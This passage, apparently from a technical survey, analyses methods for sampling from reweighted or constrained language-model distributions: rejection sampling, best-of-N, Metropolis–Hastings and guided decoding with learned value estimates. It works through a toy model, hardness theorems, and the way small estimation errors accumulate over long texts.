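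Small differences in certainty compound over a long text. Suppose α = 2, and the squared next-token probabilities sum to 0.82 at each of the next 100 steps if one token is chosen, and to 0.80 if another is chosen. The ratio of the two tokens' ζ values is then (0.82/0.80)¹⁰⁰, or about 12.

Temperature is exact if ζ is the same for all possible next tokens, as *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) points out. The toy model happens to meet this condition, because the endings have probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 after A and 0.9 and 0.1 after B, so their squares sum to 0.82 in both cases. With α = 2, both methods begin with A 94 per cent of the time and lower the share of good endings from 26 to 7 per cent, because the model's most probable response is a bad one.

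A program can compute the power distribution's potential token by token, without a judge of finished text or a forecast of later tokens. Sampling from the distribution still requires V, because the right probability for a token depends on the factors that later tokens will contribute.

### Adding a reward to the logits

Like ARGS, many steering methods add a prefix reward to each candidate's log-probability. Chittepu and colleagues write the common form as

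log p0(t | x) + w r(xt)

where w is a weight. After the softmax, the probability of t is proportional to p0(t | x) exp(w r(xt)). With w = 1/β this looks like the target for φ = exp(r/β), but it applies the formula for complete responses to prefixes.

In the toy model, the sampled distribution depends heavily on the numbers given to prefixes. Let a good ending have reward 1 and a bad one reward 0, with β = 0.455 as before, so the target is the soft one.

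| Reward for the prefixes A and B | Probability of A | Probability of a good ending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 and 0.9, the average final reward | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| 0.268 and 0.958, the soft value W | 0.47 | 0.76 |

In the first row, the reward arrives only at the end, and S(y) equals φ(y). The result is still wrong because the local normalisers differ (1.8 after A and 8.2 after B). Raising w would not correct the first token, because A would keep probability 0.8 at any weight.

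The second row uses a perfect forecast of the average final reward, and it overshoots. The target requires the average of exp(r/β), whose logarithm times β is W. In that average, a good ending after A counts nine times as much as a bad one, so A should get more weight than its average reward suggests. Only the third row matches the target. Adding a process reward model's output to the logits therefore does not sample from the soft target, even if the model predicts the chance of success perfectly. For the hard target, that prediction is exactly V, and the program should multiply the token probabilities by it.

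Rashid and colleagues describe the next-token probability in their version of this rule as a ratio of two reweighted distributions, one for texts that include the new token and one for texts that stop before it. Each has the form of base probability times exponentiated reward. The two may be inconsistent, because summing the first over all possible new tokens does not generally give the second. The rule therefore differs from sampling from a single reweighted distribution, which they show to be intractable. They present their method as a compromise, and Chittepu and colleagues say that all reward-guided methods of this kind share the same approximation.

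### When a shortcut is good enough

Many users want one valid answer and do not care how often the program would have produced another. Botta and colleagues define a separate task for this case, which is to find any acceptable response that the model can write. Their examples are proofs and working code. Masking with a correct test solves this task if the text ends before the length limit. In the toy model every masked response is acceptable, so these users are not affected by masking producing approach A too often.

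This defence applies only to what the mask checks. A JSON grammar guarantees that a program can read the output, but the user also wants the right contents, which depend on the model's probabilities. In the example by Park and colleagues, every string was grammatical, but most did not meet the request.

Training the model can improve a shortcut's results. *GrammarRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to adapt a model to a grammar, then takes the most probable allowed token at each step. Across three tasks and three model sizes, this scored 9.8 points higher on average than the same decoding without the training. On two of the tasks, it matched or beat methods that use ten times as much generation to approximate the target distribution. The tasks call for a single good output, so the scores do not measure whether the outputs follow any particular distribution.

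Distorting the target distribution may even be desirable. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) lists two other common shortcuts alongside temperature: top-k sampling, which keeps the k most probable tokens at each step, and top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set whose total probability exceeds p. With p = 0.95, the product of local normalisers over 100 tokens can lie anywhere between 0.006 and 1, so the distortion can be large. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compared such methods with globally normalised versions on the Pythia language models, and the global versions did worse in most configurations. The researchers sampled the global versions only approximately, which may explain part of the result. But nobody chose the top-k target because it represents what users want, so matching it more closely is no obvious advantage.

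The shortcut is unsuitable when the frequencies themselves matter. Park and colleagues mention generating random numbers and varied test cases for a program, and Nie and colleagues mention probabilistic database queries. A program that masks tokens can check for a mismatch with little extra computation, because it already computes every local normaliser. If their product differs by orders of magnitude between sampled responses, the sampler is far from the target. Similar products are weaker evidence that it is close, because a sampler that rarely produces B gives few chances to observe that B's product is different.

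## Sampling with scores for complete responses only

Masking and reward-guided decoding distort the target because they score prefixes with something other than V. A sampler can avoid this problem by scoring only complete responses, which requires no forecast of how a prefix will continue. The base model writes the responses, and the sampler computes φ for each one and uses these scores to decide which to return. Rejection sampling, importance resampling, best-of-N and Metropolis–Hastings all work this way, but they can discard an enormous number of responses.

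### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling needs a number M that is at least as large as the potential φ(y) of every response y. The program draws a response y from the base model, returns it with probability φ(y)/M, and otherwise discards it and draws again. This is the same as conditioning on a judge's acceptance, so the returned response is an exact sample from the target.

Each draw succeeds with probability Z/M, so the program needs M/Z draws on average. In the toy model with the hard potential, M is 1 and the average is 1/0.26, or 3.85 draws. With the soft potential, the average is 9/3.08, or 2.92. About 5 per cent of runs with the hard potential need more than ten draws.

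For a hard potential, M is 1, but a learned reward may have no known maximum. If M is larger than necessary, the output stays exact, but the average number of draws rises in proportion to M. For example, M = 90 in the soft case would take 29 draws. If M is too small, the output follows the wrong distribution, and the error can't be detected from the accepted text. With M = 4, the program would have to accept a good ending with probability 9/4. It can only accept with probability 1, which has the same effect as lowering the potential from 9 to 4. Good endings then make up 58 per cent of the output instead of 76 per cent.

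Rohatgi and colleagues analyse a version that needs an upper bound C on the ratio π(y)/p0(y) rather than a bound on φ. The program sets K = 4C, draws 4K log(4/δ) responses and averages their potentials to get an estimate Ẑ of the normalising constant Z. It then draws new responses and accepts each with probability φ(y)/(KẐ). The factor of 4 in K keeps these probabilities at or below 1 even if Ẑ is only a quarter of Z. If the program accepts nothing within a fixed number of draws, it returns a response from the base model. The output distribution is within total variation distance δ of the target. For the hard potential in the toy model and δ = 0.01, the program draws 369 responses to estimate Z and then about 15 more before accepting one.

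One way to reduce the waste is to draw from a model that succeeds more often. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, train a model q to imitate the hard target, then draw from q until a response satisfies the constraint. Every output is acceptable, but its distribution is q conditioned on acceptance, written q′ here, which generally differs from π. They prove that

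KL(π, q) = KL(π, q′) − log(acceptance rate of q)

Neither term on the right can be negative, so training q to be close to π limits both the error in the output and the number of wasted draws.

For example, the earlier model q chooses A and B with probability 0.5 each. Half of its responses end well, so the program needs 2 draws on average instead of 3.85. But only 10 per cent of the accepted responses begin with A, compared with 30.8 per cent under the target. The divergence KL(π, q) is 0.857, of which 0.164 is the error remaining in the accepted responses and 0.693 comes from the rejected draws.

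The program could remove this error by accepting each response with probability proportional to p0(y)φ(y)/q(y). It would then accept every "A, good" response but only a quarter of the "B, good" responses, and would need 6.15 draws on average. This is more than with the base model, even though draws from q succeed almost twice as often. The average number of draws in exact rejection sampling depends on the largest ratio of target probability to proposal probability, and this ratio is high here because q produces "A, good" too rarely.

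### Choosing one of N responses

Importance resampling fixes the number of draws in advance. The program draws N responses from a model q, gives each one the importance weight w(y) = p0(y)φ(y)/q(y), and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. If q is the base model, the weight is φ(y). With the soft potential, a good ending is then nine times as likely to be picked as a bad one from the same batch.

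Zhao and colleagues explain that the average weight in a batch is an unbiased estimate of Z. In the soft example, this estimate averages 3.08 over many batches of any size. The program's pick is still biased for finite N, because the program divides each weight by the total for its batch. With N = 1, the weight has no effect. With N = 2, both responses end badly 55 per cent of the time, and the program then has no good ending to pick.

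Best-of-N also draws N responses from the base model, but returns the one with the highest score. Here it breaks ties at random. In the toy model, its chance of a good ending is 1 − 0.74^N, since it fails only if all N responses end badly.

| N | Good endings, importance resampling (soft potential) | Good endings, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
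| 8 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Limit | 0.76 | 1 |

Importance resampling approaches the soft target from below, with an error roughly proportional to 1/N for large N. Best-of-N passes the target between N = 4 and N = 5 and continues towards 1. Increasing N therefore makes importance resampling more accurate, but makes best-of-N select more strongly for high scores. This stronger selection is useful if the score is right, and a later section examines what happens if the score is flawed.

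For the toy model, best-of-N also samples from a reweighted distribution, but with a different potential. Best-of-5 ends well 78 per cent of the time and leaves the odds between the two good responses at 4 to 9. This is the target distribution for a potential of about 10 for good endings and 1 for bad ones. On a prompt with a base success rate of 1 per cent, the same N corresponds to a potential of about 5.1 against 1, so a fixed N does not correspond to a fixed β. With more than two possible scores, best-of-N depends only on their order. A response gets the same advantage over another whether its score is slightly higher or much higher, whereas under the soft target the advantage depends on the size of the difference.

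With a hard potential, importance resampling from the base model and best-of-N both return a random acceptable response from the batch if there is at least one. That response is an exact sample from the hard target. If none is acceptable, which happens 30 per cent of the time with N = 4, all the importance weights are zero and best-of-N returns an unacceptable response. Drawing a new batch in that case turns both methods into rejection sampling.

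Neither method can make a response more than N times as probable as it is under the base model. A program must draw y before it can return it, and the chance that y appears among N draws is at most N × p0(y). If the number of draws varies, the same limit applies with the average number in place of N. The hard target makes each good response in the toy model 3.85 times as probable, so any program that returns one of its draws from the base model needs at least 3.85 draws on average to sample from the target exactly. Rejection sampling needs 3.85 on average.

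### Metropolis–Hastings

Metropolis–Hastings keeps one complete response and repeatedly considers replacing it. Let g(y′ | y) be the probability of proposing y′ when the current response is y. The program accepts the proposal with probability R, or with certainty if R exceeds 1, where

R = π(y′) g(y | y′) / (π(y) g(y′ | y))

If the program rejects the proposal, it keeps y for another step. Both target probabilities contain the factor 1/Z, which cancels, so the program doesn't need to compute the normalising constant Z.

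If the base model writes each proposal from scratch, then g(y′ | y) is p0(y′), and

R = p0(y′) φ(y′) p0(y) / (p0(y) φ(y) p0(y′)) = φ(y′) / φ(y)

The program compares the two potentials and needs nothing else. To see why this leads to the target, suppose that the current response already has distribution π. The probability of being at y and moving to a different response y′ is

π(y) × p0(y′) × min(1, φ(y′)/φ(y)) = p0(y) p0(y′) min(φ(y), φ(y′)) / Z

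This expression stays the same when y and y′ change places. Moves in the two directions therefore balance, and the distribution remains π.

In the soft toy example, a proposed good ending always replaces a bad one, and a proposed bad ending replaces a good one with probability 1/9. If the program starts with an ordinary response, the chance of a good ending rises from 0.26 to 0.70 after five proposals and 0.752 after ten. The method does not need a bound on φ and can stop at any time, but its output becomes exact only as the number of proposals grows without bound.

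The speed of convergence depends on Z/M, where M is the largest potential. The same ratio determines how many draws rejection sampling needs on average. From any current response, the chance of moving to y′ is at least p0(y′)φ(y′)/M, which equals π(y′) × Z/M. Each step therefore behaves, with probability Z/M, like a fresh draw from the target. After k steps, the total variation distance from the target is at most (1 − Z/M)^k. If rejection sampling needs a million draws on average, this bound falls below 0.01 after about 4.6 million steps.

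With a hard potential, the program must also start from an acceptable response. If it finds one by drawing repeatedly from the base model, it has done rejection sampling and already has an exact sample, so further steps don't improve it. The steps are useful if the proposals come from another model. With the model q that chooses A and B equally often, they would gradually raise the share of A among acceptable responses from 0.1 to the correct 0.308. Kim and colleagues tested this combination and found that it converged very slowly. They point out that each move to a new acceptable response takes at least as much computation as a full run of their rejection sampler.

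#### Keeping part of the response

Redrawing the whole response discards good text along with bad. Karan and Du instead choose a random position, keep the text before it and let a language model rewrite the rest. Their target is the power distribution, but the same method also works with a potential from a judge. If the base model rewrites the suffix and the length is fixed, the probabilities of the prefix and both suffixes cancel, and R is again φ(y′)/φ(y). If the length can change and the program picks the position uniformly from the current response, R must also be multiplied by the old length divided by the new one. Without this factor, the program would return short and long responses in the wrong proportions.

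Rewriting a suffix can help when a response goes wrong near the end, because the program keeps the good beginning and generates only the new tokens. It must still sometimes rewrite from the start, because in the toy model, changing only the ending can never turn a response that begins with A into one that begins with B. Karan and Du choose the position at random and may choose the beginning, so the chain can reach every possible response and does converge. But they warn that the number of steps can grow exponentially with the length of the text.

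*Other proposals.* *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* (Forristal, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2023) proposes each new text by having a language model paraphrase the whole current text. Earlier work changed one token at a time, which makes some improvements hard to reach. For example, changing "How are you?" to "How art thou?" one word at a time passes through "How art you?", which the sampler will probably reject because it is ungrammatical.

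Forristal and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-7B's paraphrases of a 13-token sentence, a target for which exact samples were available. After 10 proposals, the average log-probability of the samples was closer to the correct value than the older method's was after 130 single-token proposals. This is some evidence of greater accuracy, although two different distributions can have the same average log-probability. They also changed the acceptance ratio because the paraphrasing model often returned the text unaltered, and they acknowledge that this change gives up the strict guarantee. In their applications, they ran ten chains and kept the highest-scoring result. This best-of-N step moves the output further from the target.

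The guarantee also depends on knowing the probability of each proposal. *Principled Gradient-Based MCMC for Conditional Sampling of Text* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2024) examines samplers that treat words as points in a continuous space, move in the direction that improves the score, and then round to a nearby word. Suppose "water" and "beer" should be equally likely, but "beer" has neighbours such as "booze". Rounding then often produces a neighbour instead of "beer", so "water" appears too often. The paper shows that three earlier samplers of this kind do not converge to their intended distributions. The usual acceptance step cannot correct two of them in practice, because calculating the probability of a rounded move requires an infeasible integral. Drawing proposals uniformly from all token sequences would avoid this difficulty, but nearly all of them would be gibberish, which the program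 would reject.

### Coverage, and how the cost grows with length

Coverage measures how much the target raises probabilities above those of the base model. Rohatgi and colleagues define it at two levels:

- Sequence-level coverage is the largest value of π(y)/p0(y) over complete responses. It equals the largest potential divided by Z.
- Action-level coverage is the largest value of π(t | x)/p0(t | x) over prefixes x and next steps t. By the exact next-token rule, it is the largest value of V(xt)/V(x).

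Sequence-level coverage is the average number of draws that rejection sampling needs with the best possible M. Action-level coverage plays a similar role for a sampler that knows V and accepts or rejects one token at a time.

Suppose a model writes D random bits, and the only acceptable response is D zeros. The target gives this response probability 1 and the base model gives it 1/2^D, so sequence-level coverage is 2^D. At each step, the target raises the probability of a zero from 1/2 to 1, so action-level coverage is 2 for any D. Sequence-level coverage is so much larger because the ratios at each step multiply. In the earlier example of 100 letters without a c, the ratio at each step is only 1.5, but the product over 100 steps is about 4 × 10¹⁷, which is the number of attempts needed.

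Botta and colleagues use the string of D zeros to compare how many model calls two methods need, where each call produces one bit. Rejection sampling needs 2^D attempts on average, with D calls per attempt, so it averages D × 2^D calls. A program with a perfect test for whether a prefix can still succeed redraws each bit until it is zero, which takes two calls per bit on average, or 2D for the whole string. For 40 bits, rejection sampling averages about 44 trillion calls, compared with 80 for the program with the test.

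The toy model is a counterexample to another claim by Rohatgi and colleagues, that action-level coverage is never greater than sequence-level coverage. After A, the hard target raises the probability of a good ending from 0.1 to 1, a ratio of 10, while sequence-level coverage is only 3.85. The ratio for the whole response is smaller because the target first multiplies the probability of A by 0.385. Not counting end tokens, exact token-by-token rejection sampling would draw about 7.3 tokens per response here, and whole-response rejection sampling about 7.7, so knowing V saves very little in a model with two steps. This does not affect their main point, that the saving can be exponential over many steps.

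### Whether a cleverer method could avoid the cost

Botta and colleagues show that for some tasks, no program can do much better than rejection sampling, even if it uses information from failed attempts, which rejection sampling ignores. This holds even when the program only has to find one acceptable response.

Their Theorem 1 generalises the hidden-string example to D bits. The model chooses its first D − 1 bits by fair coin tosses, and writes an acceptable string only if they match the hidden string. The program is given everything about the task except the hidden string, and can query the model for the next bit after any prefix.

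A prefix with fewer than D − 1 bits always produces another coin toss, which carries no information about the hidden string. A prefix with exactly D − 1 bits reveals only whether it is the hidden string. The program can therefore do no better than try the 2^(D−1) candidates one by one. Making random choices does not help. A randomised program is a random choice among deterministic ones, each of which is slow on average over random hidden strings, so the randomised program must be slow for at least one hidden string. This step is Yao's minimax lemma.

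Botta and colleagues state a lower bound of 2^(D−1) expected calls, but a search in random order needs only about half as many, so the argument supports a bound of about 2^(D−2). Rejection sampling needs D × 2^(D−1) calls, so even the best method can reduce the number of calls only by a factor of about 2D. For 20 bits, that factor is 40, and the best method still needs about 262,000 calls.

Botta and colleagues' prefix test would not remove the difficulty, because every proper prefix passes it. A sampler with access to V could solve the task immediately, because V drops to zero at the first bit that differs from the hidden string.

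#### A limit for every level of coverage

The work required for the hidden-string task grows exponentially with length, but a related limit applies when coverage is moderate. Rohatgi and colleagues consider programs that can only draw responses from the base model and evaluate their rewards. They prove that for any coverage bound C up to 2^H, where H is the length in bits, some tasks require a number of reward evaluations proportional to C.

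The proof starts with a uniform base model and a random set S that contains a fraction 10/C of all strings. Strings in S have potential C, and all others have potential 1. For C = 1,024, S contains about 1 per cent of the strings, Z is about 11, and S has about 91 per cent of the probability under the target. In a second task, every string has potential 1, so S has only about 1 per cent of the probability.

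A program that makes at most C/40 evaluations, here 25, has at most a one in four chance of finding a member of S. Unless it finds one, it cannot distinguish the two tasks and must behave the same way in both. The two targets are too different for such similar behavior to produce output close to both. A program therefore needs more than C/40 evaluations to guarantee a total variation distance of at most 1/4 on every such task. Rejection sampling needs about 93 draws in this example, so it can be improved by at most a constant factor.

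This result applies only to programs that treat the judge as a black box. A program that can inspect the judge may do much better. For instance, if the judge is an automaton that forbids a letter, the backward recursion computes V directly, no matter how rare the acceptable strings are.

#### When everything is known

Inspecting the model and the judge does not always help. Theorem 2 of Botta and colleagues uses a model that generates each bit by a fair coin toss, together with the knapsack judge described earlier. The model can generate every string, so any acceptable response is a solution to the knapsack problem. A program that always found one in time polynomial in D would solve knapsack in polynomial time.

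Knapsack is NP-hard, so such a program would also give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no such method exists. The program has all the information it needs here, so the only obstacle is computation. Theorem 1, by contrast, concerns the number of calls to the model and doesn't depend on any conjecture. Botta and colleagues note that knapsack is only weakly NP-hard. If the weights are small whole numbers, a table of reachable totals solves it quickly, so the hard cases involve weights with many digits.

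Even a very simple judge can make exact computation infeasible if the model is complicated. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of computing the probability that a text of T tokens ends in the word "love". For a general autoregressive model, this requires summing over about V^T sequences, where V is the vocabulary size. If the tokens were independent, the distribution of the last token would be enough. But estimating the probability is much easier than computing it exactly. Ten thousand sampled texts usually determine it to within one percentage point, and if one text in a hundred ends in "love", rejection sampling finds such a text in about a hundred draws.

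### Why training cannot always remove the difficulty

Every target has an exact next-token model, by the equivalence between next-token models and sequence scores. Training a network whose next-token probabilities already incorporate V might therefore let us do the extra computation only once, but the exact model may need an entry for every prefix.

Kim and colleagues prove that an efficient version does not always exist if P ≠ NP. Their base model writes a problem and then a candidate solution, and the judge checks the solution, which is easy to do. The problem could be a logical formula such as "(a or not b or c) and (a or not d)", and the solution would assign true or false to each letter. The target contains only solvable formulas, each followed by a correct solution.

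Suppose a next-token model for this target could compute each step in time polynomial in the length of the text. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to a formula's tokens would give the formula's total probability, which is positive exactly when the formula has a solution. This would determine in polynomial time whether any formula has a solution, which contradicts P ≠ NP.

This result builds on *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021), which puts far fewer limits on the model and its training. The network can grow with the length of the text, and its parameters can come from unlimited data and computation, or even from an oracle that supplies the best values. Under a somewhat stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, some distributions with easily computed sequence scores still have no efficient next-token model unless the number of parameters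 grows faster than any polynomial in the length. For some of these distributions, even approximating the next-token probabilities is hard.

Lin and colleagues compare four families of models by what each one gives up.

| Family | Compact parameters | Fast scoring of a text | Fast sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Energy-based models | Yes | Yes | No |
| Next-token models with hidden variables | Yes | No | Yes |
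| Lookup tables | No | Yes | Yes |

Next-token models have all three advantages, but cannot represent every distribution that the other families can. The reweighted target belongs to the energy-based family. A model with hidden variables can make choices that do not appear in the final text. For example, it could first choose truth values and then write a formula that they satisfy. This produces solvable formulas quickly, but computing a formula's probability requires summing over all the hidden choices of truth values.

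Under these theorems, a network may still approximate a target well enough for a particular use. The theorems concern exact or near-exact representation as texts grow longer, and they don't give a length at which a real network must fail. Kim and colleagues therefore combine training with rejection at generation time, so that the network fails less often and the judge rejects the remaining failures.

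### Worst cases and trained models

One objection to these hardness results is that nobody trains a language model to hide a secret string or asks it to sample random knapsack solutions. A hardness theorem shows only that no method works quickly on every task in a class, so a method could still work quickly on nearly all the tasks people care about. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) explicitly treats the model as part of the input to the problem, so its complexity results apply to a whole class of models and do not establish that any particular trained model is hard to condition.

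For many tasks, trained models also succeed often enough for rejection sampling to be practical. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small Transformer to write balanced brackets and tested it on 12 unusual openings, chosen because it completed them correctly only 1 to 10 per cent of the time. They used rejection sampling to estimate the correct distribution of completions, which takes 10 to 100 short responses per accepted sample. Karan and Du cite studies in which base models, given many attempts per problem, solved more problems than models trained further with reinforcement learning. Repeated sampling from the base models must therefore produce correct solutions to many of those problems.

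Botta and colleagues reply that real models often behave unpredictably on improbable text, and that such text becomes more common as responses grow longer. A program then has to query the model many times to learn how it behaves on such text. Their construction therefore plausibly describes a real obstacle, but they do not measure how often trained models resemble it.

Rohatgi and colleagues' limit for moderate coverage is more relevant to ordinary use because it does not require success to be extremely rare. It still concerns constructed tasks, and a real judge may have structure that a program can exploit. But on every task, including everyday ones, a program that only draws whole responses from the base model and returns one of them needs at least as many draws as the sequence-level coverage to sample exactly. With a hard potential, that minimum is one divided by the base success rate.

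Success rates can fall quickly when many parts of a response must all be correct. If a model gets each step of a proof right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it completes a 50-step proof about once in 194 attempts and a 200-step proof about once in 1.4 billion. Real errors are not independent, and a model may notice and correct them, so these figures only illustrate how fast the number of attempts needed can grow. Automated red-teaming is difficult because it searches for harmful outputs, which a well-trained model rarely writes.

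An average success rate can also lead to a large underestimate of the draws needed. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on one half of its prompts and once in 10,000 attempts on the other half. Rejection sampling then needs an average of 2 draws on the easy prompts and 10,000 on the hard ones, or 5,001 across all prompts. Estimating from the average success rate of about 25 per cent would give only four.

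A small trial on each prompt gives partial warning that rejection sampling will need too many samples. If several of 100 responses pass the judge, rejection sampling is practical and there is no need to estimate V. If none passes, the success rate is probably below 3 per cent, but the trial can't show whether it is 1 per cent or one in a trillion.

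## Estimating the expected future potential, and how errors accumulate

Drawing whole responses takes too long when the base model rarely succeeds, and computing V exactly is impossible for most models and judges. The remaining option is to train a network V̂ to estimate V from the prefix. Training needs no human labels for unfinished text, because the base model generates the responses and the judge assigns their potentials.

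### Regression on finished responses

The most direct method draws responses from the base model, computes φ for each, and trains V̂ to predict that score from every prefix of the response. For a prefix x of a response y, the loss is

(V̂(x) − φ(y))²

averaged over many responses and added up over prefix lengths. Each response gives only one noisy label per prefix, but the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the labels, which is V(x). After A in the toy model with the hard potential, a tenth of the labels are 1 and the rest are 0. A prediction v then has an average loss of 0.1(1 − v)² + 0.9v², which is smallest at v = 0.1.

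FUDGE, which Yang and Klein published in 2021, treats the task as classification. Its loss is

−φ(y) log V̂(x) − (1 − φ(y)) log(1 − V̂(x))

This loss requires potentials between 0 and 1, and after A it is also minimized at 0.1. Mudgal and colleagues, who introduced controlled decoding in 2023, use the squared error and call V̂ a prefix scorer. In Zhao and colleagues' formulation of these losses, the prefixes can come from any source, as long as the base model generates the continuations.

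This method is inefficient when success is rare. If the base model succeeds 6 times in 10,000 attempts, nearly all labels are 0, and a network that always returns 0 has an average squared error of only 0.0006.

### Enforcing the recursion

A second method uses the fact that V(x) is the average of V(xt) over next tokens t from the base model. Soft Q-learning, named after a method in reinforcement learning, penalises departures from this recursion on a logarithmic scale:

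(log Σ p0(t | x) V̂(xt) − log V̂(x))²

For a complete response, the loss is (log φ(y) − log V̂(y))². Training adjusts only V̂(x) in the first formula and treats the sum over next tokens as a fixed label.

The data can be prefixes and responses from any sampler, since the sum contains the base model's next-token probabilities. The labels are less noisy than single outcomes. However, each label depends on other estimates, so errors spread from later prefixes to earlier ones. With the soft potential in the toy model, if V̂(B) is correct at 8.2 but V̂(A) is 2 instead of 1.8, the label for the empty prefix is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8.2 = 3.24 instead of 3.08. The logarithm rules out potentials of exactly 0, so a hard potential needs a small positive number in place of 0.

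### Contrasting target samples with model samples

Zhao and colleagues propose contrastive twist learning, which compares distributions over prefixes instead of predicting scores. For prefixes of a given length, let π̂(x) = p0(x) V̂(x) / Ẑ, where Ẑ makes the probabilities sum to one. The loss is KL(π, π̂), added up over all lengths. The part that depends on V̂ is

−(average of log V̂(x) under π) + log Ẑ

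Training raises log V̂(x) in proportion to π(x) and lowers it in proportion to π̂(x), so V̂ rises for prefixes that are more common in target samples than in the model's samples. In the toy model with the hard potential, if V̂ starts out equal for A and B, π̂ gives A probability 0.8, while the target gives it 0.308. Training therefore lowers log V̂(A) in proportion to the difference, 0.492, and raises log V̂(B) by the same amount. It stops when V̂(B) is nine times V̂(A). The values could be 0.1 and 0.9, or 0.2 and 1.8, because the loss doesn't determine their scale. The scale doesn't affect the next-token rule.

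KL(π, π̂) is used instead of KL(π̂, π) because it heavily penalises a V̂ close to zero on a prefix with substantial probability under the target. Such an underestimate could make a sampler drop good responses early.

This loss needs samples from the target, but V̂ is supposed to help produce those samples. Zhao and colleagues describe several ways to get them. If the base model succeeds often enough, rejection sampling provides exact samples, and a slow search during training makes later generation faster. For some tasks, a program can simulate the condition. To train for reviews with a given star rating, it lets the base model write a review and then draws a rating from a classifier's probabilities for that review. The review is then an exact sample from the target for that rating. In other cases, the program draws responses with the current V̂ and weights them by their true potentials,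 which works poorly if hardly any of them are good.

SIXO uses a related loss, training a classifier to distinguish target prefixes from base-model prefixes. With equal numbers of both, the correct odds that a prefix x came from the target are π(x)/p0(x), which equals V(x)/Z. For A, the odds are 0.308/0.8 ≈ 0.1/0.26 ≈ 0.385.

### Guided decoding

Guided decoding puts V̂ in place of V in the exact next-token rule and rescales:

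q(t | x) = p0(t | x) V̂(xt) / Σ p0(t′ | x) V̂(xt′), summed over all tokens t′

In the toy model with the hard potential, suppose V̂(B) is correct at 0.9, but V̂(A) is 0.2 instead of 0.1. The probability of A is then 0.16/(0.16 + 0.18) = 0.471 instead of 0.308. If the program uses the true potential for the last token, every response still ends well, but the total variation distance from the target is 0.163.

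The rule needs an estimate for every candidate token. Zhao and colleagues design V̂ so that one evaluation of the network returns the values for the whole vocabulary. For the last token, they use an approximation of φ, because the true potential may come from a separate classifier that would have to run once per candidate. In experiments with large vocabularies, Rohatgi and colleagues draw 32 candidate tokens from the base model and choose among them in proportion to V̂. Evaluating V̂ repeatedly favours small networks, which may be too simple to represent V well.

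### A small bias that grows with length

Mistakes at individual tokens can be harmful even if all estimates are close to correct. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example based on the earlier task of avoiding the letter c in a random text of a's, b's and c's. Their V̂ equals V, except that it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is an a.

With ε = 0.1, no estimate is off by more than 10 per cent. Guided decoding never produces a c, but it selects a with probability 1.1/2.1 = 0.524 at every step, compared with 0.5 under the target.

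| Length | Average number of a's, target | Average number of a's, guided decoding | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.2 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 524 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 0.98 |

The surplus of a's grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the random variation in their number grows only with the square root of the length. Their ratio is therefore of order ε times the square root of the length. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the total variation distance is at least a constant times this ratio until the distance approaches its maximum of 1. An observer can therefore almost always tell which distribution a single text of 10,000 letters came from, although the judge accepts every text from both.

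The estimates distort the output so much because guided decoding applies the same bias at every step. It produces a text containing k a's with probability proportional to 1.1ᵏ. For 100 letters, this factor ranges from 1 to about 13,800, even though each estimate is off by at most a factor of 1.1.

Errors without a consistent direction also accumulate. If the factor of 1.1 occurred at random on half of all prefixes, regardless of the latest letter, the typical total variation at 100 letters would be about 0.13 instead of 0.19. But the share of a's would stay close to one half, because the errors would favour a after some prefixes and b after others. So whether a user would notice accumulated error depends on whether it consistently favours some visible property.

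### An estimate that lags by one token

In a second example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model writes H fair bits, the reward is the share of ones, and β = 1/H. The potential is then e raised to the number of ones, so the target chooses each bit independently, with probability e/(1 + e) = 0.731 for a one. The correct V is

V(x) = ((1 + e)/2)ⁿ × e^(number of ones in x)

where n is the number of bits still to come. Now let V̂(x) be the correct value of the prefix without its last bit. The ratio of V̂ to V is 1.86 if that bit is a zero and 0.68 if it is a one, so every estimate is correct to within a factor of 2.

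Guided decoding compares V̂ after a zero with V̂ after a one. These are always equal, so it samples from the unmodified base model and gets an average reward of 0.5 instead of 0.731. The penalised objective J is about 0.12 below its maximum for any length, and the total variation distance from the target exceeds 0.98 for 100 bits.

This V̂ still contains nearly all the information in V, but each value comes one bit too late. It shows whether the previous bit was a good choice only after guided decoding can no longer change that bit.

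Training can produce a similar delay. Rohatgi and colleagues constructed a task with blocks of five bits, in which the base model chooses the first four at random and sets the fifth to their parity (0 if the number of ones is even, 1 if it is odd). A response succeeds if the last bit of every block is 0. The fourth bit therefore determines whether the block will end in 0, but to predict this, V̂ has to compute the parity of four bits, which networks learn slowly. After the fifth bit, V̂ only has to check whether that bit is 0.

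The networks did learn the second kind of position much sooner. If V̂ detects failure only after the fifth bit, guided decoding has an even chance of getting each block right, so an attempt at an eight-block response succeeds with probability 1 in 256. The task is artificial, but it is motivated by ordinary text, where a finished step of a solution is often easier to score than an unfinished one.

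In a task with balanced brackets, Rohatgi and colleagues also recorded when guided decoding first made a valid ending impossible. For one prompt where guided decoding succeeded about half the time, these errors were most common at the fourth, fifth, sixth and eighth of 17 symbols. The average V̂ dropped quickly after such errors, so the network was better at detecting them than at preventing them.

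### Estimates that are exact for another potential

The errors in the letters example are so damaging because V̂ violates the recursion. For a prefix x that ends in b, V̂(x) is correct, but the average of V̂(xt) over next letters t is 5 per cent higher than V̂(x), so the local normalisers do not cancel.

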